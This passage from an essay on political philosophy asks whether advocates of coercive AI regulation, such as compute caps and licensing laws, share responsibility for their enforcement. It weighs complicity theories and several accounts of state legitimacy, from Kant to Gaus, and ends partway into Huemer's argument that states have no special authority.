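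Lepora and Goodin measure a contribution partly by how essential it is. Smuggling a rifle past security to an assassin is essential if the murder could not have happened otherwise. A back-up assassin who never fires makes a potentially essential contribution, since the first one might have missed. A contribution also counts for more if it comes late in the chain of events or is hard to reverse. Someone who makes a plan contributes more than someone who goes along with it.

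By these measures, most advocates contribute little. Their work comes early and a legislature can undo it by voting no, whereas an arresting officer acts late and the effects are much harder to undo. The contribution of a senior adviser whose draft becomes law almost word for word is far more essential than that of someone who signs a petition, although both might say they are campaigning for the same cap.

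Reagle gives Lepora and Goodin's formula for the blame that a contributor bears:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the contributor acts voluntarily, knows they are contributing, and knows the act is wrong. Badness is how wrong the main act is. Shared purpose is how far the contributor shares the wrongdoers' aims.

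Suppose the arrests of the two engineers were wrong, and each factor runs from 0 to 1, with values chosen only for illustration. The badness of the arrests is 0.5. The drafter and the letter-writer each have a responsibility of 0.8 and a shared purpose of 0.5, but the drafter's contribution is 0.5 and the letter-writer's is 0.001. The drafter's blame is then (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6, and the letter-writer's is just over 0.4.

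The letter-writer contributed 500 times less, but she gets two thirds as much blame, almost all of it for her purpose. This is hard to accept. The formula does not multiply shared purpose by badness, so someone who shared a petty thief's aims could get as much blame as someone who shared a murderer's. Slim's review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* (2013), describes the framework as "a bit clunky" but useful for thinking through a predicament. The framework works better as a list of things to consider than as a calculation.

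Purpose still matters. The man who hires a killer fails if the victim lives, whereas the advocate succeeds completely if every company obeys the cap and the police never arrest anyone. She wants the state to threaten punishment but hopes it will never have to punish anyone.

But she cannot treat the arrests as a side effect. A threat works only if the state is prepared to carry it out, and she asked for an enforceable law because she thought some companies would ignore voluntary rules. She intended officers to use force if the company refused to stop, and this counts as intending force even though it is conditional.

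### When no one person makes a difference

A single voter is very unlikely to decide a national election. If people are responsible only for the difference they make, almost no voter is responsible for any law, even though voters together choose the government. Christopher Kutz, whose book *Complicity* (2000) is central to this debate, thinks this view of responsibility is mistaken. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, explains why with the example of the airmen who firebombed Dresden in 1945. Perhaps no single airman changed the number of dead, but there would be something morally defective about one who said that he therefore didn't care what had happened.

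Under Kutz's Complicity Principle, quoted in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer 2018), I am accountable for a wrong that others do if I intentionally participate in it, "independently of the actual difference I make". A participatory intention ties me to the group, meaning that I do my part in order to achieve the group's goal. If I buy wine and you buy cheese for a picnic, the picnic explains both purchases, and each of us can say "we had a picnic".

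Lawson (2013) would widen the principle so that knowingly taking part is enough for blame, whatever one's goal. This change matters for a clerk who processes the ministry's fines and does not care about AI, but it makes little difference to the advocate, who knew about the goal and shared it.

Kutz also considers people who describe their part too narrowly. Miriam has pacifist leanings and does Defense Department-funded research in a university laboratory, on a technology that will probably go into weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes no sense without the goal of the department that funds it. Pauer-Studer agrees that Miriam's excuse is weak but thinks Kutz relies too much on psychology, because some people can deceive themselves comfortably. Pauer-Studer instead asks whether a person's description of her role is coherent, given the rules and aims of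 her institution. A lobbyist who says "I only asked for a cap, I had nothing to do with arrests" fails this test if the bill she lobbied for contained ten-year prison terms.

Bazargan-Forward has another explanation of how people can share responsibility without making a difference. In his example, a villain asks criminals for donations to hire an assassin, and hundreds give, together far more than the job costs. No single donation is needed, yet all the donors seem liable for the murder. He argues that the villain in effect promises to use the money for the killing, and that by giving on those terms the donors make the villain their agent, someone who acts on their behalf.

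How far one person or group acts as another's agent depends on how the two see each other, how much is at stake and how firm their agreement is. If a political party promises a compute cap and someone votes for the party because of that promise, the party becomes her agent to some extent. The stakes are high, but the agreement is loose, because she can't sue if the party changes its mind, and because its members also represent people who voted against them. A legislator who receives a letter from her but promises nothing is hardly her agent at all.

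Even if responsibility does depend on making a difference, a small chance of making one is only a limited defense for the advocate, because it reduces the good she can expect to do by the same factor as the harm. Suppose that her two years of letters raised the chance of the cap becoming law by one in 100,000, and that the law would save a million lives and wrongly imprison 20 people. Her expected contribution is then ten lives saved and 0.0002 wrongful imprisonments, which is the same ratio as for the law itself. If she thinks her letters matter enough to be worth writing, she should also accept that they matter enough to give her some share in the coercion.

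### Voters and people who write laws

Beerbohm (2012), in *In our name*, applies these ideas to citizens of a democracy. He holds that people are liable for helping to cause political injustice through their democratic roles. A vote almost never decides who wins, but it changes the tally, and a president who wins by a wide margin can more easily claim a mandate. On his view, people who vote for a representative sponsor what that representative does with the state's power, and they are accessories if the representative acts unjustly.

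Citizens who deliberately act together to bring about an injustice go further and become co-principals. Beerbohm also thinks the moral risk rises when people work on the content of legislation, for example through a ballot initiative, because they are doing some of the legislators' job. If the compute cap is unjust, the advocate's vote makes her an accessory, and she could have been a co-principal if she had helped to write the cap and put it on the ballot. Researchers who draft a model treaty take a similar risk if governments adopt their text.

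People who don't lobby can also be complicit in injustice. Beerbohm argues that even citizens who vote against an unjust government bear some responsibility, because they support and benefit from the institutions it uses. People can also become accessories to an injustice by doing nothing about it or by not bothering to find out about it. He wants citizens to reduce their "complicity footprint" mainly by thinking harder about what justice requires. If a government wrongs its people by letting companies endanger them, someone who never lobbied for AI regulation may share in that wrong.

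One reviewer of Beerbohm's book, who found his account compelling overall, noted that ordinary voters might reasonably deny being accessories in any meaningful sense. They choose between candidates on dozens of issues before anyone knows which will come up. They can't see most of what happens in committees, and a legislator's vote that looks unjust may be part of a bargain for something more important. It is also unclear how to rank citizens by complicity. One might have voted for a decent candidate who later supported an unjust war that nobody foresaw, another for a candidate with no chance of winning, and a third might have abstained to avoid being involved.

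These are good excuses for most voters, but the advocate can't use them. She campaigned on one issue for two years, knew what the bill said, and chose her party because of it. The people who care most about a law and study it most closely have the least excuse if it turns out to be unjust.

The reviewer also worried that a focus on one's own complicity could become narcissistic, a concern with staying blameless when it would be more useful to design institutions that do less wrong. An advocate uneasy about the engineers' sentence would probably do more good by campaigning for a shorter maximum term than by working out her exact share of the blame.

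### The United Fruit Company

Someone who asks for force can be at least as responsible as whoever uses it. McMahan (2004) gives an example in *The Ethics of Killing in War*. In 1954, executives of the United Fruit Company persuaded the Eisenhower administration to organise and direct a coup against Guatemala's democratic government, which had nationalised some of the company's uncultivated land to help peasants. The new regime gave the land back.

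McMahan thinks the executives, who probably never fired a shot, bore "at least as great a degree of responsibility" for the killing as the soldiers who carried it out. His account of the events is only a few sentences long, and historians disagree about how much the company's lobbying influenced an administration that also feared communism. If Eisenhower would have ordered the coup anyway, the executives contributed less. But if they persuaded him, McMahan's judgement is hard to reject, because they started the whole thing for their company's benefit, while many of the soldiers were following orders.

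Lobbying for unjust force can therefore be as bad as using it. But McMahan picked a clearly unjust coup and lobbyists with exceptional access, so the example does not show that lobbying for force is usually as bad as using it. He thinks voters and taxpayers normally contribute very little to an unjust war. The AI advocates most like the executives would be the heads of a powerful company who privately pressed a government to use force against a rival's data centres, mainly to protect their own profits.

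McMahan also separates responsibility from blame. Someone who reasonably but wrongly believes that her cause is just can be responsible for the harm it does without being blameworthy. This could be true of an advocate who studied the evidence on AI risk in good faith and got it wrong. An advocate who repeated alarming claims without checking them would be more to blame.

### The people who refused to vote

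In September 1838 a peace convention in Boston founded the New England Non-Resistance Society, whose members believed that Jesus had forbidden all resistance to evil by force. Their founding statement, the *Declaration of Sentiments Adopted by the Peace Convention* (reprinted by Teaching American History), argues that governments enforce their laws "virtually at the point of the bayonet", and that Christians must not force people to do right by threatening them with prison or death. It concludes that Christians may not be legislators or judges, and therefore may not elect others to these offices as their "substitutes".

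The signers also refused to sue anyone, because a court would use force to recover what they had lost. They would let a thief who took their coat have their cloak too. Adin Ballou, in *Non-Resistance in Relation to Human Governments* (1839), drew the same conclusions about voting and having offenders punished through the courts. Leo Tolstoy reprinted the Boston declaration in *The Kingdom of God Is Within You* (1894) and praised people who refused to serve as soldiers, police or jurors.

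The non-resistants took some part in politics, planning lectures, tracts and petitions to state and national governments about universal peace. This was consistent with their principles, because a government that doesn't fight uses less force. A modern non-resistant could likewise ask the state to stop building AI weapons and try to persuade engineers to leave dangerous projects. She could not ask for a compute cap enforced with prison terms, however much she feared AI.

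The non-resistants held themselves to the rule they applied to the state, and they sacrificed a lot for it by giving up self-defence as well as lawsuits. This weakens the charge that they enjoyed police protection while leaving the coercion to others, though Ballou did admit that government was "a necessary evil" for people who would not obey God, and that its restraints were better than none.

According to the non-resistants' declaration, if one man may take a life to defend his rights, communities and nations may do so too. The signers denied that any man may. Most people, including most deontologists, think that a woman may fight off an attacker. If they accept the declaration's comparison between persons and nations, they should conclude that states may sometimes use force and citizens may sometimes ask them to. The non-resistants' argument therefore gives little support to anyone who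 objects to AI laws but would call the police about a burglar.

Stephen Carter, a law professor at Yale, has a milder rule. He advises his first-year students to back a law only if they would kill someone to see it obeyed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Don't support laws you are not willing to kill to enforce* quotes his column on Eric Garner, who died after a New York police officer apparently put him in a chokehold. The police suspected Garner of selling single cigarettes. Carter argues that the police carry guns whatever law they enforce, and that no amount of training will prevent every mistake.

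Taken literally, the rule is too strict. Almost nobody would kill to enforce a parking rule, and very few parking tickets lead to a death. A more reasonable test is whether a law is important enough to justify the small risk that enforcing it will kill someone. A cap that prevented a catastrophe would easily pass. A rule about the format of a safety report might not, particularly if a public register of late reports would work nearly as well as a penalty.

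### "Not my hand on the trigger"

In 2023, people who wanted an international treaty on AI argued about whether states should be ready to bomb illegal data centres. One commenter in an online discussion said they would not bomb a data centre, even with government approval and a good legal framework, and so would not tell their country to do it either. The commenter argued that leaving the job to someone else would not make it better "just because it is not my hand on the trigger".

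Unlike the New England non-resistants, the commenter thought violence is sometimes right, as in genuine self-defence. The commenter also conceded that if nobody enforces a treaty, only the most ethical developers will keep to it, and the others will go ahead. The commenter disliked that outcome but had still declined to sign any of the public letters on AI, and thought that anyone who wants a treaty to work must also support violent enforcement if diplomacy fails.

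This is a good answer to the simple defence, because it doesn't let advocates shift all the responsibility to the people who carry out their wishes. But "never ask others to do what you would not do yourself" is too broad. I might be unwilling to amputate a leg, because I am squeamish and would do it badly, and still be right to ask a surgeon to do it. A crime victim may ask for a trial even though it would be wrong for her to imprison the suspect herself.

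A better rule is that I may not ask others to do what it would be wrong for them to do. The commenter's refusal is consistent with this rule, because the commenter objected to the bombing itself, even with legal approval. Someone can accept this rule and still ask for enforcement if they think a state may do things that private people may not.

### If the state does nothing wrong

An advocate's responsibility for enforcement is derivative, meaning that it depends on what someone else does wrong. Bazargan-Forward distinguishes this from vicarious liability, in which people answer for others, such as their children or subordinates, without having done anything wrong themselves. Derivative liability requires both a wrong by someone else and a deliberate contribution to it. He thinks that many people whom lawyers call accessories are instead directly liable for causing a wrong through another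 person, but this liability also requires a wrong.

The same is true of Lepora and Goodin's formula. If the arrests were permissible, their badness is zero, so contributing to them adds no blame. Shared purpose adds none either, because there is no wrongdoer whose purpose the advocate could share. Even a lawyer who drafted the whole law would be a party only to justified enforcement.

She could still do wrong by lying to legislators about the evidence or bribing them, even if the law was good. The law might also punish too harshly. Suppose the state may arrest the engineers but may not imprison them for ten years over a chain and a shove. Whoever wrote the ten-year maximum shares responsibility for the excess, and so does an advocate who read the clause and campaigned for it anyway. Someone who had asked only for fines would have a much smaller share, or none if she could not have foreseen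 the prison terms.

Contributing to a wrong may also be justified, at least if the constraint against it is pro tanto. Slim mentions Oskar Schindler, who consorted with Nazis and contributed to the German war effort while protecting more than 1,700 Jews. Lepora and Goodin hold that a complicit person "has a case to answer", but they would say that Schindler's complicity may still have been the best thing to do. An absolutist about coercion would reject that justification, but would also have to condemn the officers and the legislators. The objection would then be to the law itself and not especially to lobbying for it.

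Whether the advocate does wrong therefore depends on whether the state may stop the training run by force. If it may, she asked for something permissible and shares in no wrong when the law is enforced. If it may not, the legislators' freedom to refuse her does not clear her, though her honest motives and her distance from the enforcement can reduce her blame.

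## Why might a state be allowed to force people when a private person is not?

Suppose a private club, not the police, had come for the chips in the training-run case. Its members fear AI as much as the ministry does. They cut the chain, take the chips and lock the two engineers in a basement until they promise to stop. Most people would call this burglary and kidnapping, even if the club were right about the danger. If the police may do these things, something about the state has to explain why.

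Philosophers have several explanations, and each sets a condition that a state must meet before it may use force. A hypothetical law that goes further than the FRONTIER Act helps to compare them. An elected legislature forbids companies in its country to train a model using more than a stated amount of computation without a licence. A licensing office reviews each applicant's plans, tests its earlier models for dangers to other people, and must give written reasons if it refuses a licence. The company can appeal to a court. Anyone who trains such a model without a licence risks a fine, and also prison if they wilfully defy the law.

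### Kant on force that protects freedom

Kant matters most here because he was a deontologist who thought freedom required state coercion. In *The Science of Right*, he calls an action right if it can coexist with everyone else's freedom under a rule that applies to all. An action that fails this test is wrong and hinders someone's freedom. Force usually hinders freedom too, but force that stops a wrong is "a hindering of a hindrance of freedom", so it is consistent with everyone's freedom. Kant concludes that having a right includes permission to compel people who violate it. If you owe me money, for example, I am entitled to have you made to pay, not just to appeal to your conscience.

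For Kant, freedom means independence from other people's choices, which is different from getting what one wants. Ripstein, in *Authority and Coercion*, gives the example of a slave whose kind master lets him do almost anything. The slave is still unfree, because everything he does depends on the master's permission. But if I take your coat by mistake and you pull it back, you frustrate me without making me less free, since I never had a right to the coat.

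Kant's argument also doesn't cover every kind of harm. In another of Ripstein's examples, I grow mushrooms in the shade of your garage, and they die when you knock it down. You harmed me, but only by using what was yours. Similarly, an AI company does no wrong in Kant's sense when its new model ruins a competitor. A model that helped someone release a deadly virus would be different, because people need their bodies to pursue any aim.

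### Why the club may not enforce its own judgement

The club could say that it is hindering a hindrance too. Kant answers that one person's will cannot be a law for everyone else. Ripstein (2009), in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, explains this with two neighbours who honestly disagree about where their boundary lies. Neither has a duty to accept the other's opinion. If the weaker one gives way because he is afraid, his property depends on the other's strength. Kant thought people would need public law "no matter how good and right-loving" they were.

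The same problem arises with safety. Ripstein points out that I have to take adequate care not to injure you, but this principle doesn't determine how much care is adequate. If trying my best were enough, your safety would depend on my abilities and judgement. The managers in the training-run case think their model is safe, and the club thinks it is dangerous. If the managers decided, they alone would choose how much danger everyone else lived with, and if the club decided, the company would keep its chips only as long as the club approved. They need a common standard that neither sets alone.

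In Kant's state, a legislature makes rules for everybody, courts apply them to disputed cases, and an executive enforces them, so people who comply know that others must comply too. According to Ripstein, the highest court has the last word because it is authorised to decide for everyone, even though it can make mistakes. Officers who seize a company's chips act under a rule that binds them as well as the company, whereas a private club that seized them would be acting only on its own opinion.

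A. John Simmons, a philosopher sympathetic to John Locke, objects that private people impose duties on each other all the time. In his view, someone who occupies a public tennis court, registers a patent or buys a rare stamp that others were saving for gives other people a duty not to interfere. Ripstein replies that the tennis court and patent examples depend on public rules, and that buying the stamp creates no new duty because other collectors already had a duty not to take it.

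This deals with the examples, but it doesn't answer someone who asks why the legislature speaks for him when he never agreed to it. Ripstein answers that nobody can reasonably refuse all public institutions, because refusing them amounts to claiming a right to use force on others whenever one thinks best. That is a good reply to a company that rejects every outside safety standard, but it is less helpful against a company that would accept some standard and thinks this one is far too strict.

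### Could a whole people agree to the licence?

In *Theory and Practice*, Kant says that a particular law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly agree to it. If they could, he says, citizens must treat it as just, even if they would probably vote against it today. He calls this imaginary agreement the original contract and stresses that it need not have actually happened.

Kant's example is a war tax. Subjects cannot call the tax unjust merely because they think the war is unnecessary, since the war might be unavoidable and they are not entitled to decide that for everyone. But if the government taxes some landowners and exempts others of the same class, the tax is unjust, because a whole people could never agree to such an unequal burden.

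A company that thinks AI risk is exaggerated is in much the same position as the taxpayer who thinks the war is unnecessary. The company may be right, but a people could agree to require licences in case it is wrong. They could not agree to exempt one company because its owner was a friend of the president. A threshold based on computation is easier to defend because it applies to any company that reaches it.

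Whether a state may force people also depends on the purpose of the law. Kant rejects what he calls paternal government, in which the ruler decides how people ought to be happy. A licensing office could therefore refuse to license an AI model because it might help a terrorist, but not because officials thought adults were wasting their time talking to it.

Kant also denies that a people could bind itself forever to a fixed religious doctrine, because this would stop its descendants from learning more and correcting earlier mistakes. A permanent ban on AI research would raise a similar problem, though the comparison is imperfect because a creed is not a safety measure. If the ban covered the research needed to find out whether it was still necessary, later generations could not correct it. A licensing law that the legislature must review every few years would avoid this problem.

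Kant calls a government despotic if the body that carries out the laws also makes them, so the legislature, not the office, should define which risks justify a refusal. Ripstein adds that without courts there is only one party's force against another's. The FRONTIER Act delays most court challenges, which is much less serious than having no court at all, but a Kantian would want the delay to stay short.

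The imagined licensing law passes Kant's test, but so would many foolish laws, because a law passes if a people could agree to it, even if agreeing would be unwise. Kant admits that legislators can misjudge what is prudent, and he wanted citizens to correct them by arguing in public.

### The freedom of the pen

Kant thought that subjects may never resist the state by force, even if the ruler becomes a tyrant. If the people and the ruler disagree about whether the ruler has broken the original contract, each would be judging its own case, and nobody has the authority to decide between them. But he insisted that citizens may publish their objections. He called "freedom of the pen" the only safeguard of the people's rights, and added that a ruler who suppresses criticism will not learn of his mistakes. *The sole palladium of the people's rights* places the phrase in almost a century of struggles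 over press freedom in England, France and the overseas colonies, and reads it as a clear political stance for popular sovereignty.

On this view, the managers could publish evidence that the compute limit is too low and ask the legislature to raise it, but they could not chain the doors. The advocate's letters are also an acceptable way to take part in politics, though Kant's argument fits open criticism better than a private dinner with a minister.

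Some AI rules could restrict what people may publish. Banning people from publishing a training method is different from banning criticism of the government, but an engineer may need to publish technical results to show that a rule is pointless. A Kantian should therefore want any secrecy rule to leave a way to put such evidence before the legislature and the courts.

Kant's absolute ban on resistance is hard to accept. He says that the Swiss and the Dutch did "the greatest degree of wrong" by fighting for their rights, although their revolutions produced constitutions that people admired. He also denied the vote to women and servants, so the "united will of the people" was much narrower than it sounds. Varden (2010), in *Kant's Non-Absolutist Conception of Political Legitimacy*, argues against the usual reading that for Kant a state must meet certain institutional requirements before anyone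 has political obligations. The case for the licence doesn't depend on which reading is right, because the country has elections and courts, so nobody needs a revolution to change the limit.

### Locke and the people who never agreed

On Locke's simpler account, a state may rule a person because that person consented. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he starts with people who are equally free and subject only to natural law, meaning moral rules that hold even without a government. Natural law is too vague to run a society and cannot enforce itself, so people transfer their authority to a state. Whoever joins also agrees to accept majority decisions. But a government that violates natural law is illegitimate even if everyone consented to it.

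A licensing law passed by a majority would therefore bind a company that had consented to the state, provided the law respected natural rights. But such consent is hard to find. An immigrant who swears an oath of citizenship has plainly consented, but most citizens were born where they live and were never asked. Locke thought that people also consent tacitly, for instance by staying in a country. David Hume replied that one might as well say a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea. Hume also pointed out that most states began with violence.

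Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, distinguishes a state's justification from its legitimacy, which people often confuse. A state is justified if having it is better than having no state. It is legitimate over a particular person only if that person has actually consented to it. Similarly, a gym can be excellent value and still have no right to charge people who never joined. Since few people have consented, Simmons thinks that existing states lack legitimacy over most of their citizens, a conclusion many Lockeans would like to avoid.

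Consent seems to justify state force against companies better than against citizens. The founders of an AI company asked the state to register it, and in return the state limited their personal liability for its debts. They agreed to company law, whereas people don't choose to be born under a state's laws. But it is a stretch to say the founders also accepted any safety rule a later legislature might add. The company's engineers agreed to even less, since they only took a job.

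David Estlund tries to defend the idea of consent by arguing that refusing it sometimes makes no difference, because refusing would be wrong. If a plane crashes and a flight attendant tells an unhurt passenger to help the injured, the passenger can't escape the duty by saying that he does not recognise her authority. A company that refuses any outside check on a dangerous model might be in the same position. But this argument relies mainly on the claim that refusing would be wrong, and one could make that claim without mentioning consent.

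For Simmons, then, the licensing law is not legitimately binding on most of the people it covers. He accepts that even an illegitimate state may be justified in enforcing some laws, such as those against serious wrongs. But to enforce the licensing law against the company, the state would have to show that the company was doing something that others may stop by force. Robert Nozick and Michael Huemer, who doubt that states have special moral powers, would require the same.

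### Wellman and the borrowed bus

Christopher Heath Wellman's theory does not rely on consent. In *Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?*, written with Simmons, he argues that without a state, life would be chaotic and dangerous for almost everyone outside a small, close-knit community. States protect people from this danger, and they can do so only by making everybody follow the same rules.

Wellman adds that we may force someone to contribute to a rescue if other people are in serious danger and the contribution is not too great a burden. In one of his examples, a group needs a bus to escape, and three people each own part of one. A mechanic may take the parts without asking and assemble the bus. By the same reasoning, a state may make people contribute to everyone's safety.

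Whether Wellman's argument covers a licence depends on how likely the danger is, whether a licence would reduce it and how much the licence costs. The company with 2,000 H100s would have paid about $62 million for the chips at 2025 prices. If they stay useful for four years, a 90-day wait for a licence uses up about $4 million of their value. If one run in 1,000 would otherwise kill 10,000 people, and the licensing office would catch it, each wait saves ten lives on average, and $4 million seems a reasonable price. If the chance were one in a billion, each wait would save only 0.00001 lives, and forcing companies to wait would be hard to defend. Nobody knows the true chance, so someone who accepts Wellman's argument should be less sure that it justifies the licence than that it justifies laws against drunk driving.

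Force is easier to justify against a company that trains a dangerous model than against Beth, because the company creates the danger and she did nothing to cause it. But most applicants might turn out to have harmless models, and they would be much more like Beth, giving up something of theirs so that others can be safe. The mechanic ought to return Beth's part when the bus has reached safety, or pay for it. Perhaps a government should likewise compensate companies when its office takes unusually long to approve a safe model.

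Critics of Wellman argue that his principle cannot support a generous welfare state, because it starts from a strong presumption in favour of liberty that only serious danger can override. This may be a strength when the principle is applied to AI, since it would allow a licensing requirement that prevents mass deaths but not one that protects local software firms from competition.

The theory does less well at explaining what is wrong with the club, because Wellman lets the mechanic, a private person, take the parts. In practice, usually only a state can protect a whole society, because private rescuers would get in each other's way and nobody could tell which of them to obey. But this is only a limit on what private groups can achieve, so it would give the club no reason to hold back when it really could prevent a disaster. Kant's objection to the club would still apply in that case.

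### Raz and the expert regulator

Joseph Raz thinks that authorities exist to serve the people under them. Under his main principle, the normal justification thesis, an official has authority over a driver, for instance, if the driver would better do what he already has reason to do by following the official's orders than by relying on his own judgement. Drivers have good reason to avoid killing people, and they do so better by keeping to the speed limit than by each working out a safe speed.

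When the condition holds, the driver should let the order replace his own calculations rather than weigh it as one more consideration. If the limit is 50, he shouldn't reason that his unusual skill makes up for driving at 70. If he redoes the calculation each time, he loses the benefit of having an authority.

An AI company already has strong reasons not to endanger the public. Under Raz's thesis, the licensing office has authority over it if the company would act on those reasons more reliably by obeying the office than by trusting its own staff. An office with good engineers and access to the models might therefore have this authority, but proper appointment by the legislature would not be enough to give it to an office whose staff don't understand the tests.

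Raz accepts that authority can vary from person to person. He suggests that an expert pharmacologist may not be under the government's authority on drug safety, because she knows more than the officials do. Leading AI companies could claim the same exemption for their models. But knowing more is not enough to exempt an expert who also has a reason to ignore risks. A company that will lose its customers to a rival if it waits may convince itself that a model is safe, however skilled its researchers are.

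An authority can also help where nobody needs expert advice. In *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*, Fabienne Peter explained to Foisneau that neither side of the road is better to drive on, but everyone needs to choose the same one. Two AI companies might both want to spend longer on testing but be afraid to slow down first. An authority that made them both wait would help each do what it already had reason to do.

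Peter objects to Raz's theory because governments often don't know the right decision. If officials are no wiser than citizens, his theory seems to make every decision equally illegitimate, which she thinks cannot be right. In her own view, the authorities should make the decision if they have a good enough grasp of which one is right. If nobody does, legitimacy depends on the will of the citizens.

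Applied to AI, this would split the licensing decision in two. Experts may be able to measure whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, so the office could refuse a licence on its own findings. Whether a much more capable system would stay under control is far less certain, and if Scher and colleagues are right, no official could certify it as safe. Voters and legislators would then have to decide how much of that risk to accept. It could still be sensible to stop, even without knowing whether the system would stay under control.

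Even if the office has authority, using force requires a further argument. Raz's thesis explains why the company should obey, but not why officers may arrest the engineers if they don't. Philosophers on his side of the debate usually treat coercion as a backup for people who ignore a good authority. The state would still have to pass Hughes's test for enforcing a law.

### Equal votes

A society sometimes has to adopt one policy even though its experts and voters disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* describes a democratic view on which an assembly has authority, within limits, because it treats every citizen as an equal in making the law. Thomas Christiano, a leading defender of this view, argues that people are biased towards their own interests and often wrong about justice, so each of us has good reason to want an equal say. On this view, someone who ignores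 a democratic decision puts his own judgement above everybody else's.

Suppose ten people share a house and vote by seven to three to install a smoke alarm. One of the three thinks it is a waste of money and rips it off the ceiling. Even if he is right about the money, he has treated the other nine as if their opinions counted for less than his. A club that raids a data centre after losing an election treats other people's opinions this way, and so does a company that trains an AI model without a licence.

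Democratic authority ends when the majority uses it to deny people's equality. A parliament cannot take the vote away from a minority, or forbid it to speak, and then claim that people must obey because everyone had an equal say. The licensing law seems well within these limits, since it regulates a business activity and the companies can still campaign against it. An excessive penalty, such as too long a prison term, is usually a reason to change a law, not a sign that parliament had no right to legislate.

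A bigger worry is unequal influence. If the largest AI companies wrote the licensing rules in private and used them to keep out small rivals, a vote in parliament would not fully fix the problem. The people running the small companies would have had far less say in the law, even with an equal vote at the election. The same worry applies to advocates with access to ministers, since their cause does not entitle them to more power than their opponents.

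### Why a poll is not a mandate

American polls in 2026 found that the public was uneasy about AI. This is useful evidence for the democratic case because it suggests that the worry behind a licensing law extends beyond a few frightened researchers. But it falls far short of showing that the law would be legitimate.

Poll respondents usually react to a sentence or two. Someone who says yes to "stronger rules for AI" has not read a clause on prison terms, heard the other side or considered the rules' drawbacks. A legislature has to settle these details in public, and voters can throw its members out afterwards. The democratic argument depends on this whole process. A ministry that seized chips because 70% of people in a survey were worried would skip the part of the process that gives everyone an equal say.

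People can also support a political order for bad reasons. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" to describe people's belief in a political order, which polls can measure. The moral question is whether the order deserves that belief. A majority might accept a system that oppresses a minority, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes Tommie Shelby's point that the minority is often right to see such a system as illegitimate. If 90% of adults wanted to jail every AI researcher, the researchers would still have done nothing to deserve it.

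A tax can also be legitimate even if most people dislike it, and Kant thought that people might well reject a just law if the government asked them. An advocate can reasonably cite polls to persuade a legislator that supporting a licence won't end his career, but she shouldn't cite them to the company as proof that the state may use force.

### Do sceptics about AI risk have a reasonable objection?

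Public justification is the requirement that those subject to a coercive law could accept the reasons for it. John Rawls applied this mainly to a country's constitution and to basic questions of justice. On his account, political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials "all citizens, as reasonable and rational, can endorse". He wanted officials to argue from values that citizens share, such as safety and fair treatment, rather than from a religion that only some of them follow.

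An ordinary licensing law may not raise constitutional questions. If citizens can accept the procedure for making laws, a follower of Rawls could say that the licensing law is legitimate because the legislature passed it properly. The reasons for it would also be acceptable, since nearly everyone values avoiding mass death. A religious reason for the same law, such as "AI offends God", would not be suitable.

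The facts are harder to agree on. Rawls thought that public arguments should rely on common sense and uncontroversial scientific findings. There is no scientific consensus on the chance of an AI catastrophe, and the researchers in the survey that Scher and colleagues cite were divided. A legislator would mislead people if she said that science had proved disaster was near. But she could make the weaker claim that many informed people think there is a serious risk and that nobody can rule it out, which is much harder for a sceptic to reject.

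Some sceptics have never looked at the evidence, or reject it because accepting it would hurt their business. Their objections give the rest of us little reason to drop the law. Others have studied the subject and reasonably think that the danger is tiny, or that delaying new medicines would kill more people than it saved. On Rawls's view, reasonable disagreement does not entitle them to block the law. They can see that the law rests on considerations they share, even if they would have weighed them differently, and they can try to repeal it.

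Gerald Gaus is more demanding. He thinks every reasonable person must have enough reason of their own to prefer a law to having no law on the matter. Their reasons can differ, so a Christian and an atheist may support the same law on different grounds. But this requirement gives an informed sceptic much more power, because a law is unjustified if even one reasonable person lacks sufficient reason to prefer it.

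Suppose Ana fears a catastrophe, Ben worries about cyberattacks, and Clara has studied AI risk and thinks it is very small. All three rank four possible policies from best to worst.

- Ana: ban, licence, disclosure, no law
- Ben: licence, disclosure, no law, ban
- Clara: disclosure, no law, licence, ban

Disclosure is the only option that all three rank above having no law. Clara likes it because published test results might calm everyone down. The licence fails because she doesn't rank it above having no law, although Ana and Ben both want it. If the whole public were like these three, a follower of Gaus could support California's SB 53 and would have to oppose our licensing law.

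Gaus asks what people would accept if they had reasoned well enough from decent information, rather than what they think now, so a good public debate might change Clara's ranking. If it doesn't, then under his theory one thoughtful dissenter can block protection for millions. The theory also treats having no law as the starting point. Ana could fairly complain that she never accepted that arrangement either, because it lets companies expose her to a danger without asking her. Gaus would answer that only the law coerces people. That reply is convincing if the danger really is minute, but it assumes Clara's side of the argument. Some philosophers, including David Enoch, doubt that legitimacy requires public justification at all.

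The verdicts below are for the licensing law described at the start, with its elected legislature, written reasons and right of appeal.

| Theory | When may the state use force? | Does the licensing law qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Kant | To protect everyone's equal freedom, under public laws that a whole people could agree to | Yes, if it targets danger to others and treats companies alike |
| Locke | If people consented and the law respects natural law | Yes, for those who consented |
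| Simmons | Legitimately, only over people who actually consented | Mostly no, though the state may still stop some serious wrongs |
| Wellman | To rescue people from serious danger at reasonable cost | Yes, if the risk is large enough and the licence reduces it |
| Raz | To back up an authority that helps people act on reasons they already have, if force has its own justification | Depends on how good the regulator is |
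| Christiano | To enforce laws made with an equal say for all, within limits | Yes, unless a few companies or campaigners control the process |
| Rawls | Under a constitution that reasonable citizens can endorse | Probably yes |
| Gaus | If every reasonable person has reason to prefer the law to no law | Probably no, while informed sceptics remain |

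## If states have no special authority, may dangerous AI development still be stopped by force?

Michael Huemer, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, thinks that every attempt to show that states have a special right to coerce people fails. If he is correct, the police who came for the chips in the training-run case had no more right to take them than the private club would have. But the police may still have acted rightly, because anyone may use force to stop certain things.

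### The villager with a gun

Huemer's book *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013) opens in a village where thieves rob people and nobody stops them. One villager gets a gun, catches some of the thieves and locks them in his basement for a couple of years. He then asks a neighbour to pay for this service and, as Mazik (2022) retells it in *Does the state have the right to coerce?*, threatens to lock up the neighbour too if he won't pay.

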